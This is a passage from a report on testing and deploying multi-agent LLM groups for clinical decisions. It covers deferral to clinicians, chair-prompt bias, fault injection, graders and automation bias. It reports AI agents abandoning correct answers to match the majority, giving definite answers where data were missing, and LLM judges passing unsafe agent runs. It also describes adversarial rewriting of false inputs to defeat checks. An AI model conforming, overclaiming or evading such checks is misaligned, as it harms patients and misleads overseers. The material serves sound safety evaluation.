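| Unanimous after consultation | 96.8% | 96.1% | 83.7% |
| AUROC of initial votes | 69.2 | 67.8 | 66.9 |
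| AUROC of final votes | 54.3 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| Accuracy of final answer if unanimous before and after | 89.8% | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy of final answer if split two to one before and unanimous after | 59.1% | 62.7% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy of initial majority | 84.1% | 90.7% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy of final answer | 83.3% | 90.7% | 67.1% |
| Accuracy of five samples from one model | 86.3% | 91.7% | 71.5% |

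When three agents agree after consultation, a clinician needs to see their initial votes to tell whether the answer falls in the category that was right in 81–94% of cases or the one that was right in 58–63%.

The signal disappears because dissenting agents switch to the majority's answer almost regardless of who is right. On questions split two to one, the lone agent switched 59–72% of the time when it was right and 63–78% of the time when it was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues simulated what would happen if only the wrong agents switched. The votes became unanimous about as often, but the AUROC stayed at 61–68. Growing agreement is therefore harmless as long as correct agents keep their answers.

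The researchers tested two variants on the Vietnamese questions, and the loss persisted in both. The AUROC fell from 68.1 to 57.4 when each role had a different model, and from 63.3 to 55.3 when the agents read one another's full analyses instead of a summary.

Consultation also didn't improve accuracy. On MedQA, taking the most common answer from five independent samples of one model was 0.9 to 4.4 points more accurate than consultation, although the smallest difference could be due to chance. On the Vietnamese questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. Consultation used 1.4 to 2.1 times as many tokens. Agreement among the five samples identified errors better, with an AUROC of 66–78. Part of that advantage may come from the researchers sampling with more randomness than they used for the agents.

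These findings all come from open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters answering four-option exam questions. The agents all saw the same text, so they could exchange only opinions and reasoning about it. A group whose agents can open different parts of a patient's record might gain more from consulting each other.

### How many errors deferral catches

Suppose a hospital runs the Qwen group on 1,000 questions like those in MedQA, and its clinicians have time to review 200. The group gets about 167 questions wrong. If the system picks the 200 at random, about 134 errors remain among the 800 answers it issues.

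Ranking the questions by agreement in the final votes leaves about 124 errors among the 800 questions not sent to clinicians, an error rate of 15.5%. Ranking them by agreement in the initial votes leaves about 82, a rate of 10.2%. Clinicians review 200 questions either way, but those questions contain about 85 errors when the initial votes are used, compared with 43 when the final votes are used.

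The final votes do so badly because they are unanimous on 968 of the 1,000 questions. Only 32 show disagreement, so the system has to pick the other 168 it needs at random from the unanimous ones.

In the original case of the man with the new hip, the initial votes would have been enough to send him to a clinician, because the agents disagreed about the diagnosis even though none suspected an embolism. After the consultation round, the chair's recommendation had three approvals.

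Initial votes can't reveal an error that all the agents share. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a system that samples eight answers and looks up medical literature if they differ. On MedQA, the first eight answers were unanimous for 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those were wrong. On a much harder exam, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A false sentence in the record can also make the initial votes agree on a wrong answer.

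Wang and colleagues therefore test a unanimous answer by searching for evidence against it and asking the model again. The model changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of its correct ones, so the test helps but misses most errors. Their complete method also checks whether the eight explanations support one another. It issued 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong, down from 13.4%. This is a modest reduction for a rule that defers almost half of the unanimous answers.

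The method sets its deferral threshold using questions with known answers, and other systems could do the same. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 15%, and at some threshold the system answers 200 test questions and gets 18 wrong. If the true error rate were 15%, a result this good would occur only about 1% of the time, so the builder can be fairly confident that the threshold keeps the error rate below 15%. A builder who tries many thresholds needs stronger evidence for each. The reasoning also holds only if future cases resemble the test questions, and real hospital cases differ from exam questions.

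Probabilities can preserve some of the uncertainty that is lost in a vote. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different models discussed general exam questions, some of them on health, and gave a probability for every option. Software averaged these probabilities and kept each option whose average was above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the right answer stayed on the list about 95% of the time. The system answered if only one option remained and gave the list to a person if several did.

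At the end of the discussion, this rule flagged 81.9% of the cases in which the models agreed on a wrong answer. Simple cut-offs on the averaged probability caught about as many, so a builder can start with one of these. The 95% is an average over all cases, and the right answer may stay on the list much less often for unusual patients. In the earlier study of altered guidelines, models were often confident in their wrong choices, so a hospital needs to check stated probabilities against its own cases before relying on them.

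### How a chair's instructions change the ruling

When a chair agent decides for the group, its prompt can influence the decision more than the evidence does. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) used seven agents to simulate a spine surgery department and tested them on 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. They generated the case reports and risk assessments once and reused them word for word in every run, changing only the prompts of the chair and its deputy.

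One chair had no persona and could run the meeting however it chose. The consultative chair had to ask at least two junior colleagues for opinions. The autocratic chair had to rule quickly and dismiss objections, and the avoidant chair had to stress risks, seek more evidence and prefer not to operate. Each chair ruled on every case three times.

| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
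|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| More tests first | 42% | 48% | 7% | 95% |
| Surgery planned, now or later | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| All three runs of a case agree | 50% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The direction of these effects is expected because the prompts come close to specifying them. But the effects remained large when the prompts described only personality and didn't mention treatment or tests. With those prompts, the autocratic chair chose to operate now in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%. In a smaller test on ten cases, replacing the model behind the chair and deputy changed the rate by only 3 to 20 percentage points. A seemingly harmless line about the chair's personality could therefore affect how soon a patient has surgery.

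Bai and colleagues did not judge which rulings were right, and the published treatment was only one team's choice. They changed the chair's and deputy's prompts together, so the effects cannot be attributed to either prompt alone.

### Agreement that comes from a fixed bias

The autocratic and avoidant chairs' three runs agree far more often than those of the chair with no persona. This is weak evidence that they are more reliable, because a chair that ignored the patients could agree with itself almost as often. If it chose at random, with a 90% chance of operating each time, its three runs would agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). At the autocratic chair's rate of 93%, they would agree 81% of the time. The autocratic chair's runs actually agreed 85% of the time.

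Chance-corrected agreement accounts for this. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure, compares pairs of runs on the same case. It equals (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Two runs with the autocratic chair agreed 90.0% of the time, against 87.6% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.20 (2.4/12.4). Two runs without a persona agreed 65.0% of the time, against 49.5% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.31. With 20 cases, the difference between the kappas is too uncertain to show that the autocratic chair was less consistent. But once chance agreement is taken into account, the rise in full agreement from 50% to 85% is not evidence of greater reliability.

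In one case, a 75-year-old man had increasing trouble walking, with signs of both cord compression in the neck and excess fluid in the brain. Without a persona, the chair recommended surgery in one run, conservative care in another and more tests in a third. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. His surgeons did perform that operation, but his walking kept getting worse over the following year, and he then needed a shunt to drain the fluid. A system that sends cases to a clinician when repeated runs disagree would have sent this one if the chair had no persona, but not if the chair was autocratic.

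Sampling a single model repeatedly has the same weakness. It can show whether the model's answer varies from run to run, but not whether a bias affects every run.

### A procedure for deciding and deferring

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Save each agent's answer before it reads anything from the others. Free-text answers are hard to compare, so each agent should also choose from a fixed list of actions, such as operate now, order more tests or treat without surgery. Software should count the votes, because a summariser may misreport them.
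2. Use the initial votes to decide which cases go to a clinician. If the group consists of copies of one model with the same record, five independent samples are a cheaper source of votes and probably a better one. The hospital can set the threshold by how many cases its clinicians can review and how many errors remain among the rest.
3. Consult only where the initial votes or samples disagree. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, stopping when the three initial votes agreed cut the average from nine calls per question to between 4.5 and 7.0, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure. Another version took five samples and consulted only if fewer than four agreed. It was clearly more accurate than sampling alone in just one of six comparisons, by 2.0 points.
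4. Keep the deferral flag even if the agents agree after consultation. An answer from a split group was right at most 63% of the time on MedQA, which is too low to issue without review. Consultation can still help the clinician by collecting the facts and open conflicts behind the split.
5. Defer for other reasons as well, such as a missing test result, a conflict the agents could not settle, or a failed check of the record. Unanimous initial votes can't rule out an error that every agent shares.
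6. Test the chair's prompt as a separate component. The builder can store the agents' reports for a set of cases, replay them to chairs with several differently worded prompts, including a neutral one, and run each chair at least three times. The results should include how often each chair chooses each action, and agreement both before and after correction for chance. If a harmless change of wording reverses the ruling on a case, a clinician should decide it. The builder should repeat the test whenever anyone edits the prompt or changes the model.

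## Testing the group before it is used

Published results describe other people's groups, models and cases, so a hospital has to test its own group before any clinician relies on it. Besides accuracy on clean cases, the builder needs to know what the group does when one input or agent is wrong, and how often it gives a dangerous answer without warning.

### The order of the tests

The tests need cases from the hospital's own records. For each case, clinicians should agree in advance on the right answer, the answers that would be dangerous, and the findings that a sound answer depends on. People who tune the prompts should not see these cases.

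1. Run the complete group on the clean cases, at least three times each. Testing the agents separately is not enough. Scale AI's researchers cite work by Bedi and colleagues on clinical agent groups, in which better scores for the components did not reliably predict the accuracy of the whole system.
2. Run the strongest single model on the same cases, first once and then with repeated sampling, on the equal terms described earlier. Let it defer about as many cases as the group.
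3. Plant one fault at a time, starting with each source in the input map and continuing with each role, including the summariser and the chair.
4. Let an attacker adapt. A person or a second model reads the group's output and rewrites the most damaging faults, because fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, as they did for the check of judgments against findings.
5. Score the process in all these runs as well as the answers. The logs show whether an agent opened the necessary source, whether the key facts reached the chair, and whether anyone answered an objection.
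6. Repeat the tests after any change of model, prompt or tool.

### Planting a fault

Dangerous faults may be too rare to wait for, so engineers introduce them on purpose, which is called fault injection. Zhou and colleagues used it to study disrupted messages and note that it makes failures controllable and repeatable. The builder runs the same case with and without the fault and compares the results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) does this with a single wrong value in a tool call. Because results also vary by chance, each version needs several runs.

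*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes a method for making such edits. An editing model changes only one name, date, relation or quantity in the chosen text. The researchers also disable whole roles by replacing their output with a placeholder, and run a control that changes only the style of the text. For the man with the new hip, a builder could remove the scan date from the summary, replace the radiology agent's report with "no report available", and, as a control, reword the summary without changing its content. If the rewording changes the recommendation too, the group is unstable, and the builder can't conclude that the missing date caused the change.

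That recipe counts a refusal to answer as an error. A hospital should count deferrals separately, because sending a case with a corrupted input to a clinician is often the best thing the group can do.

A planted error can lead to the same wrong answer for different reasons. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that an agent may see evidence against the error in time, too late, or never. If the radiology agent opened the imaging system, found no scan and still accepted the error, the builder has to change how the group handles conflicts. If no agent could open the imaging system, the builder has to give the group access to it. The test log should therefore record when contradicting evidence appeared and which agent read it.

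### Planting a bias in one role

The fault can also lie in an agent's instructions. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, Hassan, Liu and colleagues simulated consultations with four agents running on GPT-4.1: a patient, a doctor, a specialist and one that supplied test results. They tested 22 cognitive biases and 11 prejudices about patients by adding a biased instruction to the doctor's prompt, such as a reminder of a recent cancer case or a statement of distrust toward patients from a certain group.

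Premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too early, lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy on MedQA cases fell 32 percentage points, from 80% to 48%. The prejudices with the largest effect, about race on MedQA and about weight on cases from a medical journal, each lowered accuracy by 24 points.

Each accuracy figure comes from 25 cases, so the 32-point drop is the difference between 20 and 12 correct diagnoses. Accuracy fell in all 66 comparisons, but all the comparisons on a question set use the same unbiased run of 25 cases. If that run scored high by chance, every bias would look harmful. A score of 20 out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 61% to 91%. Some of the other models tested did better with a biased prompt. The study is a good reason to include biased instructions in a test plan, but a hospital needs far more cases to measure their effect on its own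 group.

Besides the prompts, builders can vary the agents' roles, the length of their exchanges and the information available to them. *Multi-Turn LLM Systems for Diagnostic Decision-Making* reports that accuracy also depended on all three.

### Reading the results

The table gives results for the invented hospital's group, which makes eight model calls per case. Each row covers the same 300 cases. A severe error is an issued answer that could kill or permanently harm the patient. "Flagged" is the number of cases in which the system marked a statement as doubtful.

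| Test | Right | Wrong, not severe | Severe error | Deferred | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, one answer | 249 | 42 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Single model, eight samples | 213 | 21 | 6 | 60 | – |
| Group, no fault | 216 | 19 | 5 | 60 | 6 |
| False test result in the notes | 138 | 84 | 36 | 42 | 24 |
| Altered guideline | 186 | 36 | 12 | 66 | 90 |
| Radiology agent invents a scan | 189 | 18 | 6 | 87 | 231 |
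| Summariser drops a key fact | 207 | 21 | 9 | 63 | 30 |
| Chair told to rule quickly | 231 | 26 | 13 | 30 | 0 |
| False result, rewritten up to five times | 96 | 105 | 63 | 36 | 18 |

On clean cases, the group gave three more right answers than repeated sampling. Suppose only the group was right on 15 cases and only repeated sampling was right on 12. That split could easily arise by chance, so the hospital has no evidence that discussion helps.

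The group flags most invented scans, defers more cases and makes only one more severe error than without the fault. A false result in the notes does much more harm, raising severe errors from 5 to 36. Deferrals fall from 60 to 42 because the agents agree more often. The hospital should fix this fault first, especially since an attacker who can rewrite the text causes 63 severe errors.

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a chair. The quick chair issues 15 more right answers than the normal chair, but it also makes 13 severe errors instead of 5, because it rules on cases that would otherwise have gone to a clinician.

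### Equal accuracy, different risks

Two systems can be right equally often but differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In this invented comparison, each is right on 240 of 300 cases, counting both the answers it issues and those it defers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 60 |
| Severe errors among the wrong answers | 12 | 24 |
| Cases deferred | 60 | 15 |
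| Wrong answers deferred | 36 | 6 |
| Severe errors deferred | 9 | 3 |
| Severe errors issued | 3 | 21 |

Both systems would score 80% on a benchmark. System A issues 18 fewer severe errors but sends clinicians 45 more cases to review, 15 of which it had answered correctly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, looked for such differences in real models. Six models each answered 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital three times, and two emergency physicians scored the answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar average scores, 12.9 and 13.1 out of 15. But on cases involving rare diseases, misleading first findings or harm from treatment, 25.7% of GPT-5.1's answers failed, compared with 12.3% of Claude's. GPT-5.1 also gave more dangerous answers (12 of 162, compared with 5), although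 these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

The paper's main example is weaker. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 both had a failure rate of 7.6%. DeepSeek missed more rare diseases and first findings misled Gemini more often, but each difference was only two answers.

In the repeated runs, the physicians found at least one dangerous answer for 34 combinations of case and model, and in 31 of these the model gave a safe answer in at least one other run. One patient seemed to have had a stroke but actually had a tear in the aorta, which can make anti-clotting drugs fatal. The two highest-scoring models, Gemini and DeepSeek, each reasoned correctly in two runs but recommended such drugs in the third. If a model goes wrong on a case in one run out of three on average, a single test run misses the problem 67% of the time, three runs miss it 30% of the time, and five miss it 13%.

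### What a small test can prove

Suppose the group handles 50 independent cases without a severe error. If its true failure rate is *p*, it passes one case with probability 1 − *p* and all 50 with probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The usual 95% limit is the failure rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A true failure rate of up to about 5.8%, or one case in 17, is therefore compatible with the perfect result. A perfect score on 50 questions gives the same limit for the verifier in the study of four malicious assistants. For any reasonably large number of cases *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*.

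To bring the limit down to 1%, the builder needs 299 cases without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, rounded up). If one case fails, the builder needs 473 cases in total to support the same claim. A system that fails on 1% of cases has about a 60% chance of getting through a 50-case test without a failure.

The cases must be independent. Running 50 cases six times measures performance on those 50 more precisely, but it is not equivalent to testing 300 different cases. Tasks built from one template also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. According to *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), MedAgentBench, a widely used test of agents in a simulated record system, has 300 tasks but only ten templates.

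The limit applies only to cases like those in the test. It doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker looks for cases where the group fails. It also depends on the grader noticing every failure. If the grader misses half of them, 299 cases without a recorded failure support a limit of about 2%.

### The same rules with another model

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and way of working that was tested. In the study of deployment protocols and base models, Wu and colleagues applied the same fixed safety rules to five models and tested each model on two sets of 200 scenarios. The rules covered, among other things, the format of the answer, the limits of the model's authority, missing information and the patient's identity number.

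When the system replaced unsafe answers with advice to consult a clinician, at most 6% of outputs that reached the user broke a rule. When it had to release its own answer, the rate ranged from 0% to almost 50%, even with the best version of the rules for each model. The amount of work that replacing answers would create for clinicians also varied widely by model. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 98.5% of the synthetic scenarios itself, while a small Qwen model answered only 51.5%.

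Several combinations had no violations in 200 scenarios. The paper gives an upper limit of 1.9% on their violation rate. This is slightly higher than the 1.5% from the formula above because the paper uses a two-sided interval.

Answers that followed the rules were not always clinically sound. An emergency physician reviewed 30 rule-compliant answers from a larger Llama model and rated five as potentially harmful, including a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological emergency. The automated violation rate for the same system was zero. With only one reviewer and 30 answers, the true share of potentially harmful answers could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%.

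The study also shows why even small changes call for a new test. The researchers gave a Llama model extra training on safety examples. When run without the surrounding rules, the model then broke those rules more often on all three benchmarks, by 13 to 38 percentage points. The training had mainly damaged its ability to produce the required format, and adding 400 formatting examples fixed the problem. A hospital that skipped the retest would have used the damaged model believing it was safer.

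### When another model does the grading

Clinicians cannot read thousands of test outputs, so builders often ask another model to grade them. Many medical benchmarks give this grader a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain or avoid. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one medical error at a time in answers to three such benchmarks. The score usually did not change. Rubrics worked best on HealthBench, but even there their AUROC for telling the original answer from the altered one was only 60 out of 100, where guessing would score 50.

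Clinicians reviewed a sample of these errors, and in 80.3% of the reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, since nobody writing a rubric can anticipate every wrong number. Searching for evidence on each claim caught about 78% of a sample of errors that the rubrics had missed. It also flagged a claim in 55.3% of the original answers, although some of those answers may have contained real mistakes.

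When agents act in a patient's record, the grader also has to see what they did. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults, such as a tenfold overdose, a wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test, in correct runs of an agent. Six models then judged the runs. When they saw only the final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones and flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the record's responses, they flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 6% of the correct ones.

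Giving the judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made them worse at detecting misreported values. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge had identified a value that contradicted the record but still passed the run. Combining all six judges worked only slightly better than using the best one, because they tended to miss the same faults.

Ordinary software caught some of the faults that the judges missed. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory test, but a rule-based checker caught every one. Combining the checker with a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of all the faults, compared with 71% for the checker alone and 87% for the judges alone. However, Ghafouri had selected the correct runs partly because they passed this checker, so the study cannot show how often the checker would reject correct runs.

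False alarms matter most when faults are rare. If 1% of runs contained a fault, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

A grader may also share the tested system's errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model grading another GPT model's text may give high scores to mistakes that neither can recognise. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three leading models showed no systematic preference for their own answers, but a grader without this bias can still have the same knowledge gaps as the system it tests. None of the eight models in that study matched the level of agreement between physicians on all five clinical tasks.

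*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an AI grader against physicians separately for each criterion, because a grader that is good at judging completeness may be poor at judging safety. A hospital can start with fixed software checks, add a grader that comes from a different developer and can read the record, and have clinicians review a random sample of the answers that passed. The planted faults also test the grader, since the builder knows where they are.

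### From exam questions to patient records

Hospital records may contain contradictions or lack a decisive value, unlike exam questions, which supply the facts needed for one right answer. A clinical agent has to notice these problems. Scale AI's CliniCARE-Bench tests that skill with 750 cases from real, de-identified records, where the possible answers are yes, no, not enough data, and medically ambiguous. In one scenario, the agent must determine whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. If the record has only one kidney function test from that period and the result was normal, the right answer is "not enough data", because signs of injury could have peaked after the test.

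Sixteen systems answered 65.3–76.1% of the cases correctly. When a right answer counted only if the agent had taken no forbidden shortcut, their scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and their ranking changed. Every system was more likely to give a definite answer when it should have deferred than to defer when the record contained enough information to answer.

Small differences between the systems may not mean much, since three AI models produced most of the reference answers. Clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 majority answers they checked, but they had read the models' reports before deciding.

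PhysicianBench goes further by requiring agents to act. Its 100 tasks come from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and an agent has to search the record, place orders and write notes, using 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46% of the tasks in a single run and 28% in all three runs. Newer models may do better. GPT-5.5's errors usually involved missing details, such as a dose or a monitoring plan, and outright wrong conclusions were rare. Sometimes it wrote the right action in its note but never placed the order, which a grader reading only the note would miss.

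*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) adds conversation to the task, with a doctor who leaves part of the request unstated and a patient who answers ambiguously. Even the strongest models were far from reliable.

The agents in PhysicianBench worked alone, so its results do not show whether a group would do better. A hospital can find out by building a similar environment from its own de-identified records and testing both its group and its best single model there with the same planted faults.

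## Placing clinicians, monitoring and responsibility around the group

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch the errors that remain after testing. But the clinician can judge only what the system displays, and a single recommendation agreed on by the agents leaves out most of the information that would reveal a mistake.

### What a unanimous conclusion hides

Clinicians can catch advice that conflicts with what they know about the patient, such as a wrong dose, a drug the patient is allergic to or a treatment the patient has refused. A doctor who has examined the man with the new hip may find it odd that the agents don't recommend a scan three weeks after his operation. But the doctor can't tell from the conclusion that the agents first disagreed about the diagnosis, or that all three relied on one undated line. If the summary left out a remark about the missing date, the doctor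 won't see that either.

Salehi and colleagues describe the same problem in their lung cancer example. The final cancer stage and treatment plan don't show the confidence the CT agent assigned to a possible nodule, how the PET agent assessed a spot on the spine, or how another agent factored in the patient's fitness. An oncologist would need to find out all three to understand why the system did not recommend surgery.

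Clinicians can also make the same mistakes as the model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors carried out 260 difficult simulated consultations, some with an AI assistant and others with the assistant running in the background, hidden from them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, but even doctors who could not see the suggestion often made the same mistake, and a reviewer who does this gives less protection than one whose mistakes are independent of the system's.

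The assistant was still useful overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with it, compared with 62.3% without it.

### How readily clinicians accept wrong advice

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study measures trust in supposed AI advice, not the effect of a real product.

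Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), access to a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted correct advice 77% of the time when a citation supported it and 34% when none did. But physicians resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when a citation supported it and 92% when none did. The questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

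Agreement among agents also puts pressure on people to agree. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2026) tested 127 people and found that they changed their opinions faster and became more confident when most of the agents agreed. When a minority dissented, people changed their opinions more slowly and thought more carefully. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), one dissenting opinion also partly relieved the pressure to follow a panel of AI advisers. However, following a unanimous panel made people more accurate on two of the study's three tasks, which included predicting whether offenders would reoffend.

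*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians trusted wrong answers and distrusted correct ones, though they made fewer such errors with an agentic model than with a non-agentic version. A display that only makes clinicians more suspicious would therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

### What to show instead

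The clinician needs to see how the agents voted before they read one another's work, who objected, and where each decisive claim came from. For the man with the new hip, the display could look like this:

| Item | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Antibiotics and a diuretic |
| Initial answers | Cardiology: heart failure. Respiratory medicine: pneumonia. Radiology: embolism excluded |
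| Objection | Respiratory medicine: the scan has no date |
| Decisive claim | "CT angiogram negative for pulmonary embolism", from a progress note that all three agents read |
| Check against the source | The imaging system has no CT angiogram from this admission |
| Still open | Pulmonary embolism |

The fifth row is the most important, because a citation to the progress note alone could make the false claim look well supported. The display should show the quoted passage, its date and whether software found the original result.

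According to *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, a later agent adds assurance only if it goes back to the source material and contributes something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim. The display should therefore show which agents opened the imaging system and which only approved a summary.

Asking clinicians for a provisional diagnosis before they see the agents' output may help. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed each case and then read an agent's suggestions. They corrected 35.4–47.2% of their initial errors but sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Accuracy also improved when physicians used the agent while still working on the diagnosis, so the order may not matter much for accuracy. The main advantage of asking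 first is that the hospital has a record of the clinician's independent judgment.

A warning on individual cases can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Some physicians also saw a general reminder of the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

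The trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light. Also, if three models read the same false record, they might all give a green light to a wrong answer, so the display should never show green when a source check has failed. No study described here has tested a display of initial votes, dissent and sources with clinicians using an agent group.

### When a clinician joins the discussion

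Clinicians can also write to the agents during a discussion, and what they write may be wrong. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated this with MedQA cases in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*. A doctor agent talked to a patient agent for ten turns, could request tests, and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five turns. The doctor agent named its best diagnosis after every turn. The researchers inserted a hint at the point where this diagnosis changed most sharply from the previous one.

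Another agent, which knew the correct diagnosis, wrote right or wrong hints on request, and no human took part. For a patient with an epidermoid cyst, the doctor agent received a correct hint to consider dermatology and, more specifically, cutaneous cysts. That almost gives away the answer, so the study can't show how much a real clinician would help.

In the main comparison, the doctor agent was right in 50% of cases without a hint. Accuracy rose to 56% with a correct hint and to 60% when that hint included reasons. It fell to 48% with a wrong hint, whether or not the hint gave reasons. In another test, on 25 cases, wrong hints during the patient interview reduced accuracy from 60% (15 cases) to 32% (8 cases).

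The abstract mentions losses of only up to 6%, which matches the largest fall in a test of 50 cases, where hints that imitated overconfidence lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%. It leaves out the much larger fall in the smaller test. The abstract's gain of up to 40% is also a poor guide, because gains that large appear only against a baseline of 19%, from 21 cases that the doctor agent found especially hard. The paper repeats this baseline for a test of 25 cases, where every score should be a multiple of 4%, which 19% is not.

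With samples this small, the effect sizes are very uncertain, but hints moved the answer both toward and away from the correct one. Correct hints also had a drawback, since the doctor agent tended to settle on a diagnosis earlier and sometimes skipped the specialist. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) likewise found that a clinician's arguments can push a model either way.

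A message from a clinician that reaches every agent can therefore become common-source contamination. A builder can reduce this risk in several ways:

- The system collects the agents' initial votes before it passes on the clinician's message.
- Each message carries its author and time and goes through the same checks as the findings and judgments in the record.
- If the recommendation changes after the message, the display shows both versions and the evidence that caused the change.

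### Google's personal health agent

Some groups answer members of the public with no clinician in between. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google research prototype that answers questions about a user's wearable data and blood tests. An orchestrator assigns work to a data analysis agent, a medical knowledge agent and a coaching agent, then combines their output.

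The researchers compared this group with a single agent and with a version in which the three agents answered separately. Forty-five people talked to all three systems while playing the role of a study participant with a similar health profile. They ranked the full group first 46.7% of the time, the separate agents 28.9% and the single agent 24.4%. Three health coaches who read the conversations ranked the full group first in 66.7% of cases.

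The group made 6.5 model calls and took 205 seconds per response, compared with 3.0 calls and 36 seconds for the single agent. Some of the group's advantage may come from the extra computation. The study measured conversation quality over a short period and did not track health outcomes.

In the paper on Google's health AI agent, five clinicians rated the potential for harm in health summaries that the medical knowledge agent wrote on its own for 30 people. The result was no or minimal potential harm in 83%, mild harm in 15% and moderate-to-severe harm in 2%. These are probably shares of the clinicians' ratings. They can't be shares of 30 summaries, because 2% of 30 is less than one. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports safety gaps in 17% of summaries, which is a broader claim than the paper's ratings support.

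The 17% is therefore not a count of injuries or an error rate for the whole group, but it is still high for a system that the public might use unsupervised. In a separate test, 17 users judged the same agent's answers trustworthy 96.9% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the underlying model. The two tests used different answers, so they don't show that users trusted harmful ones, but they are a reason not to measure safety by public trust.

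Heydari and colleagues recommend that future versions detect high-risk questions and either refuse them or hand the user over to a clinician. They also want tests of whether such rules falsely reassure people or send too many to a clinician.

### Monitoring after launch

Physicians supervised every conversation when Google tested AMIE, a chatbot that takes medical histories, with 98 patients at one hospital. They never had to stop a chat on the preset grounds for doing so, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). By the formula used earlier for error-free tests, the true rate of stops could still be up to about 3%, given none in 98 conversations. The study had no comparison group.

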